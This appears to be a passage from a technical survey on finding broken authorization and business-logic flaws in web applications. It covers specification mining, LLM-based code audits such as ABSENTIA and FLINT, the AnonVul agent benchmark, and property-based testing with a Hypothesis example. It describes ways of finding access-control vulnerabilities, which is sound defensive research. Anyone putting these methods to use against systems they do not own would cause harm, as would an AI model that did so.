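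The researchers tested Waler on four real applications and eight student projects, and grouped its related reports into 67 alerts. According to the paper's table, 48 were vulnerabilities, 11 were bugs that an attacker could not usefully exploit, and 8 were false alarms. A tool that only counts checks would have missed some of the flaws. In GIMS, a system for managing internships, strangers could reach 14 pages. Most of these pages checked for a login and redirected strangers to the login page, but the code then went on to process the request.

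Waler took more than three days to analyze JspCart's 21,000 lines on the hardware of the time. It also raised no alerts for JaCoB, a message board in which the researchers found two serious flaws by closer analysis. JaCoB ignored the password when users logged in, and it showed everyone a list of all users and their private information. The rules that Daikon inferred from JaCoB's runs matched its code, so there was no discrepancy for Waler to detect.

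In *Toward Black-Box Detection of Logic Flaws in Web Applications*, Pellegrino and Balzarotti describe a tool that works without the source code. It reads a few recordings of web traffic in which people log in, fill a cart and pay. It groups similar requests and looks for regularities, such as an operation that nobody performs twice or steps that always come in the same order. It then tries to break these patterns by repeating, skipping or reordering steps, or by mixing values from different sessions. For example, if no recording shows a customer submitting the same voucher twice, the tool submits it twice. Five of the ten flaws it found let an attacker pay less than the full price or nothing at all.

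The recorded customers may also never have put the same product in the cart twice, though most shops allow it. A test that does this shows only that the shop accepts the repetition, and an oracle is still needed to determine whether that breaks a rule. Some of the knowledge about what counts as wrong came from the researchers, who had tailored the attacks to online shops.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Broken Object-Level Authorization Vulnerabilities in Database-Backed Applications*, relied even more on general knowledge of how applications work. They studied 101 known authorization flaws and found that four kinds of policy covered them all. Three of these give access to a user who owns the record, belongs to a group that has access to it, or controls it through a parent record, as the owner of a post controls its comments. The fourth bases access on the record's status,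 such as whether a post is still open for comments. Missing ownership checks caused 63 of the 101 flaws.

The tool BolaRay infers a program's access policy from relations between its database tables. It identifies the table of users because the program stores an id from that table after login. If a column in the table of posts refers to that id, BolaRay infers that users own posts. Databases often don't declare such references, so the tool looks for code that takes an id from one table and uses it to search a column in another. When a sensitive database query involves a record with an owner, BolaRay reports the query unless the program compares the owner with the current user or checks that the user is an administrator.

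In 25 applications, BolaRay reported 193 real flaws and 54 false ones, so about 22% of its reports were wrong. Of the real flaws, 178 were new, and the applications' maintainers had confirmed 155 of these by publication. The confirmations are good evidence that the flaws are real because maintainers are in a position to know what their application should allow.

BolaRay could flag the invoice handlers even if none of the 60 checked ownership, as long as the invoices table has a column for the customer. But it would probably also flag them in the shared office if the table recorded which employee had created each invoice. *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero Trust Principle* (2025) similarly argues that BolaRay's four models are handmade, and that such models cause false alarms when an application's policy differs from them.

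### When one agent wrote every handler

The main objection to specification mining is that a mined rule describes what a program does, while the owner cares about what it should do. Ammons and colleagues state the problem formally, with I as the set of all possible traces and C as the set of correct ones. The miner receives a training set T from I, with no labels marking the correct traces. If T can be any subset of I regardless of what C is, T carries no information about C, and the miner has no basis for choosing one rule over another.

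They get around this by assuming that the traces come from a probability distribution in which correct traces are likely and incorrect ones unlikely. *Specification Mining*, the project's web page, adds that runs contain fewer bugs than source code, and that the miner takes a "vote" on what programs commonly do. Engler and colleagues likewise assume that programmers are usually right, and say that otherwise there would be bigger problems than a few bugs.

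The results bear this out for large projects by many people. But agreement among handlers is informative only if the decisions behind them are at least partly independent. Suppose the owner wants ownership checks, and each of the 60 handlers has a different author who forgets the check with probability 0.05. On average, three handlers will lack it, and a miner can find them by comparing them with the other 57. If one agent instead writes all 60, misreads the instruction with probability 0.05 and applies its reading everywhere, the average number of faulty handlers is still three, but 95% of projects have none and 5% have 60. In either case the handlers all match, so a miner that looks for deviations reports nothing, and their agreement is no better evidence of what the owner wants than a single handler would be.

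Real agents are less consistent than this. The agent in Deng and colleagues' audit that left 11 older handlers without an access-key check made the kind of mistake that mining can catch. But agents copy some flaws from neighbouring code, as Sun and colleagues found, and most of the agents in Tenzai's test made the same mistake about negative orders, so even using several agents may not provide much independence. People copy mistakes too. Engler and colleagues found one locking error in five device drivers and another error, using memory after releasing it, in seven places.

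None of these studies measures how uniform one agent's authorization code is across a project. The conclusion that mining works less well on such code is therefore an inference from how the methods work, and the size of the effect is unknown.

A mistake that every handler shares may still conflict with something else in the project. Engler and colleagues point out that a security check must protect some sensitive action, so a check that protects nothing suggests an error. By the same reasoning, a customer column in the invoices table is suspicious if no query compares it with the current user, and so is an ownership function that no handler calls. But an agent that misread the instruction from the start may never have created the column or the function.

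Runs can provide independent evidence if the owner or real customers produce them. If the agent produces them, they may reflect its misunderstanding, just as its tests may. A single run in which customer 7 opens customer 9's invoice would make Daikon discard the correct rule.

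## Inferring the intended rules with language models

A mining tool such as Daikon doesn't use the meaning of names in a program, so it would infer the same invariants if a programmer renamed the function list_my_invoices to f17. A human reader would lose a useful clue, because "my" suggests that customers should see only their own invoices. Language models can also use names, along with comments, database tables and neighbouring handlers, as evidence of what the code is for, so the rule they infer can differ from what the code does.

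When a program is faulty, a tool that works only from its behaviour produces an odd specification that the faulty program satisfies. *Specify What?* (2024) cites a case in which GPT-4 instead wrote the intended properties of a program with a subtle bug, because the function names indicated its purpose. When researchers planted an error in another program, the models usually ignored it and described what the program was evidently meant to do. Extra facts about the code don't always help. When the models also received an analyser's report on the program's values, they focused more on specifying ranges of values and less on the program's purpose.

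### Postconditions written from comments

The early experiments worked on single functions. A postcondition is a statement that must be true whenever a function finishes, such as that the list it returns contains no duplicates. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had two models turn a function's comments into postconditions that the computer can check as the program runs. They tested this method on Defects4J, a collection of past bugs in Java projects with the faulty and repaired versions of each program.

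One of these functions arranges text into lines, and its comment gives the maximum number of characters per line. A bug made some lines too long. Without seeing the function's code, GPT-4 wrote a check that no line exceeds the maximum, and the faulty version failed it.

A bug counted as caught if some postcondition passed all the tests on the repaired version and failed at least one on the faulty version. The two models, each with two kinds of prompt, together caught 64 of 525 bugs, about one in eight. The best combination of model and prompt caught 47.

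A developer looking for an unknown bug would do worse than this, because the researchers already knew which functions the repair had changed, had tests that triggered each bug, and generated ten postconditions per function from each combination. In the best combination, 73% of GPT-4's postconditions compiled, but only 39% both compiled and held on the repaired program. Nearly half of those that compiled therefore failed on correct code, and a developer without the repaired version could not easily tell which ones.

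Even so, the models' postconditions could be more general than Daikon's. For a function that returns a starting value for a probability calculation, Daikon inferred that the result is always about 1.00002 or 1.5, because those were the values in the tests. The model's postcondition was that the result is never negative, which follows from the mathematics and exposes the bug on many inputs.

*SpecProbe* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) gave the model more of the surrounding project and let postconditions refer to values from before the function ran. It revealed 80 of 726 bugs in Defects4J (11%), using a small model trained on about 1,500 examples. For 95% of those bugs, the function that failed the check was missing from the error trace of the original failing test, so the check gave developers a new place to look. The two studies used different models but caught similar shares of bugs, which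 may mean that the comments largely limit how many bugs this method can catch.

Comments can also be ambiguous. One comment asked for a function that removes duplicates from a list, and GPT-4 wrote postconditions for two readings: keeping one copy of each repeated number, or removing every copy. The programmer wanted the second, but the comment was consistent with both.

Defects4J consists of established projects whose developers documented what they wanted. But if an agent misunderstands what was wanted, its comments and tests may repeat the mistake in its code. Authorization rules also tend to be spread across an application, so a tool has to read more than the comment above one handler.

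### Auditing an application route by route

ABSENTIA tries to recover authorization rules from an application's entire source code. Duarte and colleagues designed it for developers and security engineers auditing code they maintain. It works on routes, each of which is one address together with one type of request, such as reading or deleting.

First, an agent looks through the application's folders and list of software libraries, and reports which web framework, database and login system the application uses. It also reports how the application decides who may see which records, for instance by ownership, ranked roles, or both.

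Next, two agents independently work out which expressions in this application declare a route, read a value from a request, query the database or identify the caller. An ordinary program then searches the source for those expressions and builds a map, without assessing whether any of the code is right. For the invoice site, the map would link the address ending in /invoices/312 to its handler, the login check, the invoice number from the request and the database query.

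A fresh agent then audits each route in three steps, which Duarte and colleagues call invariant falsification:

1. It lists the properties that the route should guarantee. After reading the invoice handler and the definition of the invoices table, it might write that the server returns an invoice only to the account that owns it.
2. It looks for the code that enforces each property. The login check establishes only that the caller is a customer, and the query selects an invoice by its number alone, so nothing enforces this one.
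3. It tries to describe a request that the handler would accept and the property forbids. A customer's request for an invoice from another account fits, so the agent reports the route, citing the property, the relevant lines and the request.

If the agent finds that the code enforces a property, it reports nothing for that property. ABSENTIA never runs the application or sends the request. The description lets a maintainer check the claim against the code.

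A final stage looks for flaws that involve two routes, such as one that stores files under names the user chooses and another that serves those files without checking them. The main test contains no flaws of this kind, so it doesn't measure how well this stage works.

That test, BAC-BENCH, consists of 30 publicly disclosed authorization flaws in 25 open-source applications. The typical application has 220 routes and 151,000 lines of server code. Each flaw comes with a vulnerable and a fixed version of the application, and a tool gets full credit only if it reports the flaw in the vulnerable version and not in the fixed one. A language model judged whether a report matched the disclosed flaw. A security researcher repeated 85 of these judgements without seeing the model's answers and agreed with the model on 81.

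ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws, and 17 under the stricter rule. CodeQL and Semgrep found none, although Semgrep averaged 213 reports per application. The table shows the results as Duarte and colleagues built the system up from an agent with the same model but no map or fixed procedure.

| Configuration | Flaws found, out of 30 | Average reports per application | Reports a second model confirmed |
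|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided agent | 3 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One agent per route | 18 | 119 | 40.5% |
| One agent per route, with falsification | 19 | 77 | 50.8% |

Nearly all the gain in flaws found comes from covering every route. The unguided agent could take 200 turns but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it considered the audit finished. It had read whatever caught its attention and kept no record of what it skipped. Overseers therefore learn little from an agent's statement that it has reviewed an application unless the agent also lists what it looked at.

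Falsification added one flaw, which is within the variation between runs. Its clearer effect was to cut the number of reports by a third, but it is uncertain whether it removed the right ones. The second model, Claude Opus 4.8, confirmed a larger share of the remaining reports, but a security reviewer who checked a sample without seeing the model's verdicts confirmed 42% with falsification and 43% without. Multiplying the averages in the table suggests that confirmed reports per application fell from about 48 to 39, or from about 51 to 32 using the reviewer's percentages. These figures are rough, and several reports may describe the same defect, but falsification may be discarding real flaws that nobody has disclosed yet.

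ABSENTIA missed 11 flaws. In three cases, the route was missing from the map, so no agent read it. In the other eight, an agent read the route but didn't report the flaw. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, also found none of the three missing routes. When given the 27 routes that were on the map, Sonnet 5 reported the flaw in 22 and the original model in 19, a difference that could be due to chance. Duarte and colleagues repeated the audit five times on the eight smallest applications. On average, a single run found 68% of the flaws in those applications, and all five runs found the same 50%.

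An ABSENTIA audit cost $44 for the typical application and up to $316. Reading the reports is probably a larger burden than the price, since a maintainer gets 77 of them, about half are wrong, and ABSENTIA marks most of the reports with its highest confidence. After a code change, ABSENTIA can reuse its verdicts for routes that the change could not affect, which were 37% of routes for the typical change.

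Thirty flaws is a small sample, and the results leave out the hardest version of the problem. The flawed and fixed versions of each application have different code but the same policy, so BAC-BENCH doesn't test whether ABSENTIA would report the invoice handler at the company with private invoices but not the identical handler in the office that shares them. The 51% figure doesn't show this either, because the second model and the human reviewer judged the reports from the source code without asking the applications' owners. They could have made the same wrong guess about the policy as ABSENTIA.

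### Checks that look right

A check that resembles the correct one easily misleads models. In *Suspected Until Inspected*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found an example in a business-intelligence platform that lets users delete their access tokens. Before deleting a token, the code checks whether the caller has permission. But it lists the caller as the token's owner without looking up the real owner, so the check approves everyone. When the researchers showed a model this code and asked for authorization flaws, it reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it pointed to the useless check.

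Their system, FLINT, therefore accepts without proof a model's claim that a record needs protection, but accepts its claim that a check protects the record only if a conventional program confirms it. For each handler, the model lists the stored records that a request can select and the checks that restrict the caller, and quotes the exact line for each. The program then traces where the values in each check come from and whether the check applies on every path to the record.

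This helps with enforcement but does less to recover the policy, because FLINT starts from a general rule that any record a request selects needs a check tied to the caller and that record. The rule is wrong for the office with shared invoices. If the model outputs that no check is needed, FLINT only moves the finding to a lower tier of the report. On five complete applications, 49% of the handlers had a finding that FLINT classed as definite, though only 5% were in the top tier.

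FLINT found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of 57 popular applications, and the researchers confirmed each one on their own copy of the software. In 40 cases there was no check, and in 41 the check concerned the wrong record. Like the mining tools, FLINT also compares handlers for the same type of record and reports any handler that checks less than the others, but this comparison found only one of the 112 flaws. The researchers reported all the flaws to the developers and mention one developer, Mattermost, that had confirmed its flaw. For the other flaws, we don't yet know what the developers say they intended.

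The researchers also compared several ways of using one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 69 handlers, each taken before and after a developer fixed an authorization flaw. The table gives percentages, averaged over 35 projects. A pair counts as separated if the method reports the flawed version but not the fixed one.

| Method | Flawed versions reported | Fixed versions reported | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
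| Model reading the extracted code | 46.7 | 11.1 | 36.7 |
| FLINT | 85.2 | 27.2 | 62.8 |
| Codex agent with the whole project | 97.1 | 22.9 | 74.3 |
| Claude Code agent with the whole project | 91.9 | 12.3 | 79.6 |

The two general-purpose agents did best, without FLINT's proofs. The researchers had told them which handler to examine, whereas the unguided agent in ABSENTIA's test had to work that out itself. The studies used different models and flaws, but together they suggest that agents have more trouble choosing which handler to examine than judging it.

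An agent can still flag a flawed handler for the wrong reason. Codex flagged 40 of 41 handlers with flaws that the FLINT researchers had discovered themselves, but only 23 of its alarms were within five lines of the flawed access. FLINT flagged 33, with 28 alarms within five lines. The comparison favours FLINT because the researchers ran it on these test sets while developing it. FLINT's results also depend heavily on its model. With a larger DeepSeek model, it separated only 29.6% of the pairs, partly because that model more often failed to list any stored records, and FLINT can't check records the model doesn't list.

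Asking a model to repair a flaw also tests whether it has understood the policy, because it has to decide who should pass the condition it adds. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of 46 known flaws and asked for repairs. Their benchmark is also called BAC-BENCH but is unrelated to the one for ABSENTIA. A repair succeeded if the application then refused the forbidden request and still passed its functional tests.

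Liu and colleagues examined 2,735 repairs that could be applied and built. The most common fault, found in 23.4% of them, was expressing the wrong policy or only part of it. Only 6.0% put the check in the wrong place. In one repair, a model checked whether an account had the property "disabled". The application marks accounts as active or inactive and has no "disabled" property, so the check did nothing. The model produced a plausible name because it didn't have access to the file that defined the real one.

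Letting models request any file in the project raised the share of successful repairs from 51% to 66% and reduced the share with a faulty policy from 32% to 18%. A faulty policy was still the most common problem. Claude Code, the best agent, succeeded in 79% of its attempts.

Of 810 repairs that failed a test, 588 passed the functional tests but left the flaw open, and 169 closed the flaw but broke legitimate behavior. A maintainer who relied on the functional tests would have accepted the 588.

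### Discovering flaws in a running application

Yang and colleagues give agents a harder task in AnonVul, the test set that includes the Graylog flaw. It contains 132 business-logic flaws, including authorization flaws, that developers disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026. The agent gets an ordinary user's account on an isolated, running copy of the application and has to find what that user can do but shouldn't be able to. Each agent attempts every flaw twice, once with only the running application and once with the source code too.

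As the Graylog flaw showed, the server's replies don't reliably indicate whether an attempt succeeded, so the researchers built a relational runtime oracle for each flaw, which checks the relation between the caller, the record and the effect. The Graylog oracle responds only if the server gives a caller a real token for a different user without authorization. Other oracles look for a forbidden change in stored data, or for protected information in a reply. Each oracle had to respond to a known demonstration of its flaw and give no response on the repaired version. The researchers then read the records of all the attempts and found no oracle errors.

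These oracles work because people had already decided what the application should allow. Experts wrote each oracle from the developers' security notice and fix. AnonVul can therefore measure how well agents infer a policy, but it doesn't provide a way to check a policy that nobody has stated, and someone overseeing an agent's new application has no such notice.

The best of six systems, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23.11% of its attempts. Across all six, the success rate was 11.11% without the source code and 18.06% with it. Every system did better with the source code, by 2 to 14 percentage points. Between them, the six systems solved 63 of the 132 flaws. They solved authorization flaws more often than the rest, and did worse on flaws in workflows, such as steps that an application should accept only in a certain order or state.

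These rates count only the flaw that the researchers had in mind. In one attempt on Gitea, a site for hosting code, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects that a maintainer would have been glad to know about, but the attempt counted as a failure because the task concerned a different defect.

### What a product's name gives away

The researchers had removed product names, version numbers and other identifying details from the applications so that agents could not rely on remembering a published flaw. When they restored the names for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21.25% to 40.83%. For Copyparty, a file-sharing program, agents succeeded in all 12 attempts, up from 2 of 12.

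Some of this comes from memory of published flaws, which agents mentioned in about a quarter of the attempts with names. But agents can also learn from a name what a product is for and how it normally works, which is legitimate evidence of intent. This knowledge can mislead them too. One agent that recognised Gitea spent its time on old, unrelated flaws, and 17 attempts that had succeeded without names failed when names were included.

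Maintainers have no reason to hide a product's name from the agent that audits it, so the higher rate may be more realistic for well-known software. The rate without names is probably a better guide for an application that an agent wrote last week, because it has no public history that the model could have learned in training, although the 20 flaws were not a random sample. ABSENTIA's test left the names in. Its flaws were disclosed after June 2025, the documented training cutoff for the model's family, but the model's training data could still have included information about the applications.

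### Why the attempts failed

In the main experiment, 1,353 of 1,584 attempts failed. Yang and colleagues read the records and assigned each failure to one of five classes.

| Class | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy inference | 34.59% | The agent doesn't recognise that a user with read-only access should be unable to see an unpublished release. |
| Process control | 24.24% | The agent keeps asking for orders that don't exist and never creates one to test with. |
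| Wrong direction | 22.25% | The agent looks into exposed installation files when the flaw concerns access to another group's data. |
| Self-assessment | 14.41% | The agent takes a success code as proof of a flaw, although the page says that access was refused. |
| Evidence handling | 4.51% | The agent notices a missing check in the source code but never tests it. |

Failing to infer the policy was the most common type of failure overall, and accounted for 59% of failures by Opus 4.8, the most successful model. One explanation is that a more capable agent makes fewer mistakes in running its tests, so most of its remaining failures come from not knowing the rule. But about half of GPT-5.4's failures came from pursuing the wrong problem, even though its success rate was similar to that of some other leading systems.

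When the researchers restored the product names, policy inference accounted for only 7 of 142 failures. That fits the idea that a familiar name supplies part of the missing policy. The comparison is loose because it covers only 20 of the flaws and the researchers assigned some poorly documented failures to process control by default.

The main experiment allowed each attempt 20 minutes and $5, and each system tried each flaw once per setting. Chance affected the results. When the researchers repeated ten successful attempts, five failed, while ten repeated failures all failed again. They also chose ten unsolved flaws and allowed an hour and $50 per attempt. Eight of 160 attempts succeeded, but five of those would have fitted within the original limits, so the extra time and money explain little of the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not in the main experiment, accounted for four of the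 successes.

The longer experiment was also supposed to include GPT-6 Astra, but the provider's safeguards blocked all 20 of the model's attempts, so its performance on these flaws is unknown. The strongest models may therefore exceed the best measured rate of 23.11%. They may also exceed ABSENTIA's 19 out of 30, because that result came from MiniMax-2.5, an openly available model that Duarte and colleagues chose so that companies could audit private code on their own machines.

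## Property-based testing of rules about users and records

ABSENTIA's agents read an application's code and describe a request that would break a rule, but they never send it. In property-based testing, a programmer states the rule once, as a property that should hold for every valid input, and a library generates many inputs, runs the program on them, and checks the rule each time.

### From QuickCheck to Hypothesis

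Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, introduced the method for the programming language Haskell. Python programmers mostly use it through a library called Hypothesis. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the claim behind such a test as

for all x in X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here f is the program and X is the set of possible inputs. The precondition pre(x) is true when the program is supposed to handle x, and P(x, f(x)) is true when the output has the required property for that input. X is usually far too large to test in full, so the test uses a sample. A generator draws the inputs, ideally only ones that satisfy pre, and an oracle evaluates P on each input and its output.

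An input that breaks the property may be long and confusing, so the library shrinks it by trying simpler versions and keeping those that still fail. The first version of QuickCheck lacked this step, and a user named Andy Gill added an early form of it. De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues (2027), in *Property-based testing in Python*, demonstrate shrinking on an addition function that wrongly subtracts when its first number is above 10,000. The property is that add(x, y) equals add(y, x), and Hypothesis reports the failure x = 10001, y = 1, which helps a programmer find the faulty condition quickly.

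A property can hold for every correct program and still miss serious errors. Suppose a test of a sorting function checks only that the output is in order. As Naziri and colleagues point out, a function that drops elements would pass, and so would one that always returns an empty list. The test also has to check that the output is a rearrangement of the input. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a program that loses duplicates, sorting [0, 0] into [0]. Checking only the order would miss this bug even after a million random lists, but the fuller test exposes it quickly because random lists often contain duplicates.

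### The invoice rule over two accounts

A short Hypothesis test can express the rule that invoices are private to each account. The operations on `site` stand for helper functions that the programmer supplies.

```python
accounts = sampled_from(["A", "B"])

@given(caller=accounts, owner=accounts, memo=text())
def test_invoices_are_private(caller, owner, memo):
    site = new_test_site()
    number = site.create_invoice(owner, memo)
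    reply = site.request_invoice(number, logged_in_as=caller)
    assert reply.contains_invoice == (caller == owner)
```

For each draw, Hypothesis picks an account to make the request, an account to own the invoice, and some text for the memo line. The test creates the invoice on an empty copy of the site and requests it. The last line is the oracle. Its left side is accepted(u, r), what the code lets through, and its right side is permitted(u, r), what the owner wants.

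The handler without an ownership check fails as soon as the caller and the owner differ. Hypothesis then shrinks the memo to an empty string, so the programmer can see that the memo is irrelevant to the failure. The same line also catches the opposite mistake, where customers can't open their own invoices.

In the office where everyone shares invoices, only the last line of the test would change, to `assert reply.contains_invoice`. The site's owner may not read Python, but somebody can put that line to them as a question about who may see what.

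### The odds of drawing a failing case

The test finds a flaw only if the generator produces an input that triggers it. If each draw independently triggers the flaw with probability q, then n draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

| What the generator draws | q | Draws | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller and owner always the same account | 0 | any number | 0 |
| Caller and owner picked separately from two accounts | 1/2 | 10 | 99.9% |
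| A rare state that triggers the flaw | 1/1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| The same rare state | 1/1,000 | 100 | 9.5% |
| The same rare state | 1/1,000 | 3,000 | 95% |

A generator with only one account never finds the missing ownership check. Programmers can easily write such a generator by accident, because the natural way to test invoices is to create a customer, give that customer an invoice and request it as that customer. With a second account, if half the draws have one account request the other's invoice, a run of ten draws misses the flaw about one time in a thousand (1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024).

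The rare state might be an invoice that moved from one account to another after two customers merged, where the site still lets the old account read it. If one draw in a thousand produces such an invoice, Hypothesis will probably miss the flaw with its default of 100 draws. De Oliveira and colleagues examined 367 property-based tests from open-source Python projects, and among those that set their own number, the most common choice was 10. Ten draws are enough to find the missing check but would rarely find the merged-account flaw. The programmer could write a generator that moves half the invoices between accounts, but would first have to suspect that moved invoices matter.

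These figures are approximate because real libraries don't draw independently. QuickCheck, for instance, starts with small inputs and moves on to larger ones.

Preconditions can also skew which cases get tested. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts an element into a sorted list. Their generator made random lists and discarded the unsorted ones, so short lists dominated, and 43 of 100 tests inserted into an empty list. In a larger program that matched logical terms, more than 95% of the tests covered one easy case. Every property passed, and they warn of a "false sense of security". Writing a generator that targeted the harder cases cut the easy ones to 20–25% of tests.

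The invoice test could go wrong in the same way. If it drew account numbers from a range of a million, it would nearly always pair a customer with another account's invoice, and it would almost never check that customers can open their own invoices.

### Rules that compare two runs

A single run of the two-account test is enough to show the violation, because the reply contains an invoice that the caller doesn't own. Other leaks are visible only when runs are compared. Suppose the site refuses to show A any of B's invoices, but its search page includes them in the number of results it reports to A. A reply of "3 results" looks normal. If B deletes an invoice and A's total drops to 2, the search has revealed something about B.

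The computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for requirements on sets of runs. An ordinary property, in their sense, classifies each run by itself as acceptable or not. A hyperproperty can require that two runs agree. For the invoice site, one such requirement is

for all requests q from A, and all databases d and d′ that contain the same records for A: reply(q, d) = reply(q, d′)

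A property-based test can check this by building two copies of the site that differ only in B's invoices, sending both the same requests from A, and comparing the replies. Nobody has to work out the right reply in advance. Naziri and colleagues call an oracle metamorphic when it relates the outputs of two calls whose inputs differ in a known way.

This requirement is stricter than the two-account rule, and an owner may not want all of it. If the site numbers all its invoices in one sequence, the number on A's next invoice depends on how many B has created, so the test fails. Some companies would mind customers using invoice numbers to estimate their sales and others wouldn't, so the owner has to decide whether the failure is a bug.

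Agents already write tests of this form. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, an agent tested vLLM and SGLang, programs that run a language model for many requests at once, and checked that a response does not depend on the other requests being served. About 21% of the agent's tests in that study compared two runs, though most of these checked that results were correct and involved no secret.

### Rules that need a sequence of actions

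Testing the shop's rule that a coupon works only once takes more than one request, because the rule can break only when a customer applies the coupon a second time. Stateful testing handles such rules by generating a sequence of actions, such as adding a product, applying a coupon, removing a product and paying. The test keeps its own simple record of what should be true, in this case which coupons the customer has used, and compares it with the shop's state after every action.

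Suppose one coupon lowers the price twice in a sequence of twenty actions. Shrinking removes the actions that don't matter until the report shows only the customer adding a product, applying the coupon and applying it again. These three steps are much easier to judge than the original twenty.

A flaw is even harder to find when it depends on a sequence of actions. If it needs four particular actions in order, and the generator is equally likely to pick any of ten kinds of action at each step, a four-action sequence has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering it. A hundred such sequences have about a 1% chance. Longer sequences help, as does a generator that favours likely orders, such as paying soon after filling a cart.

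Jing and colleagues tested whether flaws of this kind are harder for agents to find. They planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and asked agents to write property-based tests from the documentation. On average, eight models found 66% of the bugs that depend on at most one condition on the input, 60% of those that need several conditions at once, and 51% of those where the rule spans several calls. These averages include runs in which the prompt did not mention property-based testing. Claude Opus 4.8, tested later, found 88%, 83% and 76% of the bugs in the same three groups.

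### What developers use it for

*Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) reports on 30 interviews at Jane Street, a financial firm that uses the method heavily. In 16 of them, developers said writing specifications slowed them down. One developer thought the most common failure was not knowing which properties to test. Another had worked on a server whose answers to queries were too nuanced to describe with logical properties. A third had trouble with hidden state (stored values that change between calls). A web application with a database has the last two difficulties.

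Developers mostly used property-based testing where a property was easy to find. The most common approach, mentioned in 17 interviews, was to compare the program with a second implementation. De Oliveira and colleagues found that comparison with a trusted implementation was also the most common type of test in open-source Python projects, at 30% of tests. An owner's rule about who may see which invoice seldom has a second implementation. When it does, for example because an agent is rewriting an old site, sending the same requests to both versions is an easy way to find permissions that have changed.

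In eleven of the interviews, developers admitted giving too little thought to whether their tests were effective. Seven described a good remedy, planting a bug on purpose to see whether the test catches it. For the invoice site, a programmer would delete the ownership condition from a working handler and run the test. If the test still passes, the generator probably never produces a request from one user for another user's invoice.

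Properties also helped people review each other's code, which came up in 18 interviews. One developer dreaded reading 10,000 lines of example tests and found a property much shorter and more convincing. This matters for reviewing agents' work, because agents can produce thousands of lines of tests in an afternoon. The interviews took place at one company, mostly with experienced users who liked the method, so they probably understate how hard it is for beginners.

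### Agents that write the tests

Finding properties requires knowing what the code is for, and language models have some of that knowledge. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave this job to an agent running Claude Opus 4.1. The agent reads a module's code and documentation, proposes properties, writes Hypothesis tests and runs them. When a test fails, it considers whether the failure is a false alarm, then either revises the test or writes a bug report.

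The researchers ran the agent on 933 modules of 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. They reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. They had a model score all the reports, and of the 21 with the highest score, 18 (86%) were valid. Ranking therefore seems to help a person with limited time, although 21 reports is a small sample.

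The 56% is uncertain too. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 70%. The share among all 984 reports may also be lower, because the researchers drew the 50 reports from the better-scoring 80%. The two reviewers often disagreed before discussing the cases, and they were outsiders to most of the packages, so they had to decide what other people's code was meant to do.

Some of the bugs were clear. The agent found that a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative numbers when drawing random samples from a distribution that has no negative values. The maintainers accepted a fix. A function in another package was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks but returned the first chunk repeatedly. The agent caught this by checking whether the chunks together made up the original dictionary.

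Naziri and colleagues tried the same agent design with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs that are harder to test, including databases, compilers and system tools. They filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers confirmed 109 and rejected three, and the other 68 were awaiting an answer. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs. The remaining 65 were new, and every program had at least one of them.

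Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The other 156 were wrong results, which an implicit oracle would miss because the program runs normally. The low rejection rate applies to reports that had already been filtered. A model discarded suspected false alarms, and the researchers reproduced each bug before filing it. Of the 30 unfiltered failures they examined from a separate part of the study, only nine were real.

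### What the documentation supplied

Naziri and colleagues also traced where the properties came from. They found the property stated in documentation for 78% of the tests and in code for 14%. About 5% had no source listed in the labels. Models did most of this labelling, and two of them agreed on the type of source in only 75% of a sample, so the percentages are rough.

One of the tests concerned cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. According to its manual, a step may follow an asterisk, so `*/2` in the day-of-the-week field means every second day, starting on Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual's rules and compared the model's schedule with the program's. The program's schedule also included midnight on Monday, which contradicted the written rule.

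So these tests mostly check intentions that somebody wrote down. The agent's instructions limit it to testing properties that the code explicitly claims to have, in its documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it. The researchers also took most of the features to test from the documentation. Neither the 78% nor the agents' success in this study is therefore good evidence of whether agents can infer unwritten rules.

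This is still useful for oversight. If the owner of the invoice site writes "customers see only their own account's invoices" in a help page, an agent can probably turn that sentence into a test that tries many combinations of accounts, and rerun it after every change. But an application that an agent wrote this morning may have no help page, or only one that the same agent wrote.

The owner's instructions also affect how many bugs the model finds. When Jing and colleagues told Opus 4.8 to write a test that fails, it usually stopped after exposing one bug and found 39% of the planted bugs overall. When they told it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documented specification, it found about 81%. The model could already write the additional tests, but the first instruction required only one failing test.

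### Evidence on access control

Few studies apply the method to authorization. *A Survey of Prevent and Detect Access Control Vulnerabilities* (2023) explains that automatic testing is hard there because each test needs a series of user interactions and the oracle depends largely on the application's business logic. The survey describes AuthScope, a tool that compares web traffic to identify the important fields in a request, substitutes other values and observes the server's response. This automates much of the generator in the two-account test, but someone still has to decide which responses break a rule.

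*Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) presents a property-based testing library designed for coding agents. Testing 14 open-source systems with it uncovered 349 bugs, including two in Cedar, an engine that applies written authorization policies to decide whether to allow a request. Testing such an engine checks whether it applies policies correctly, but not whether a company's policy matches what the company intended.

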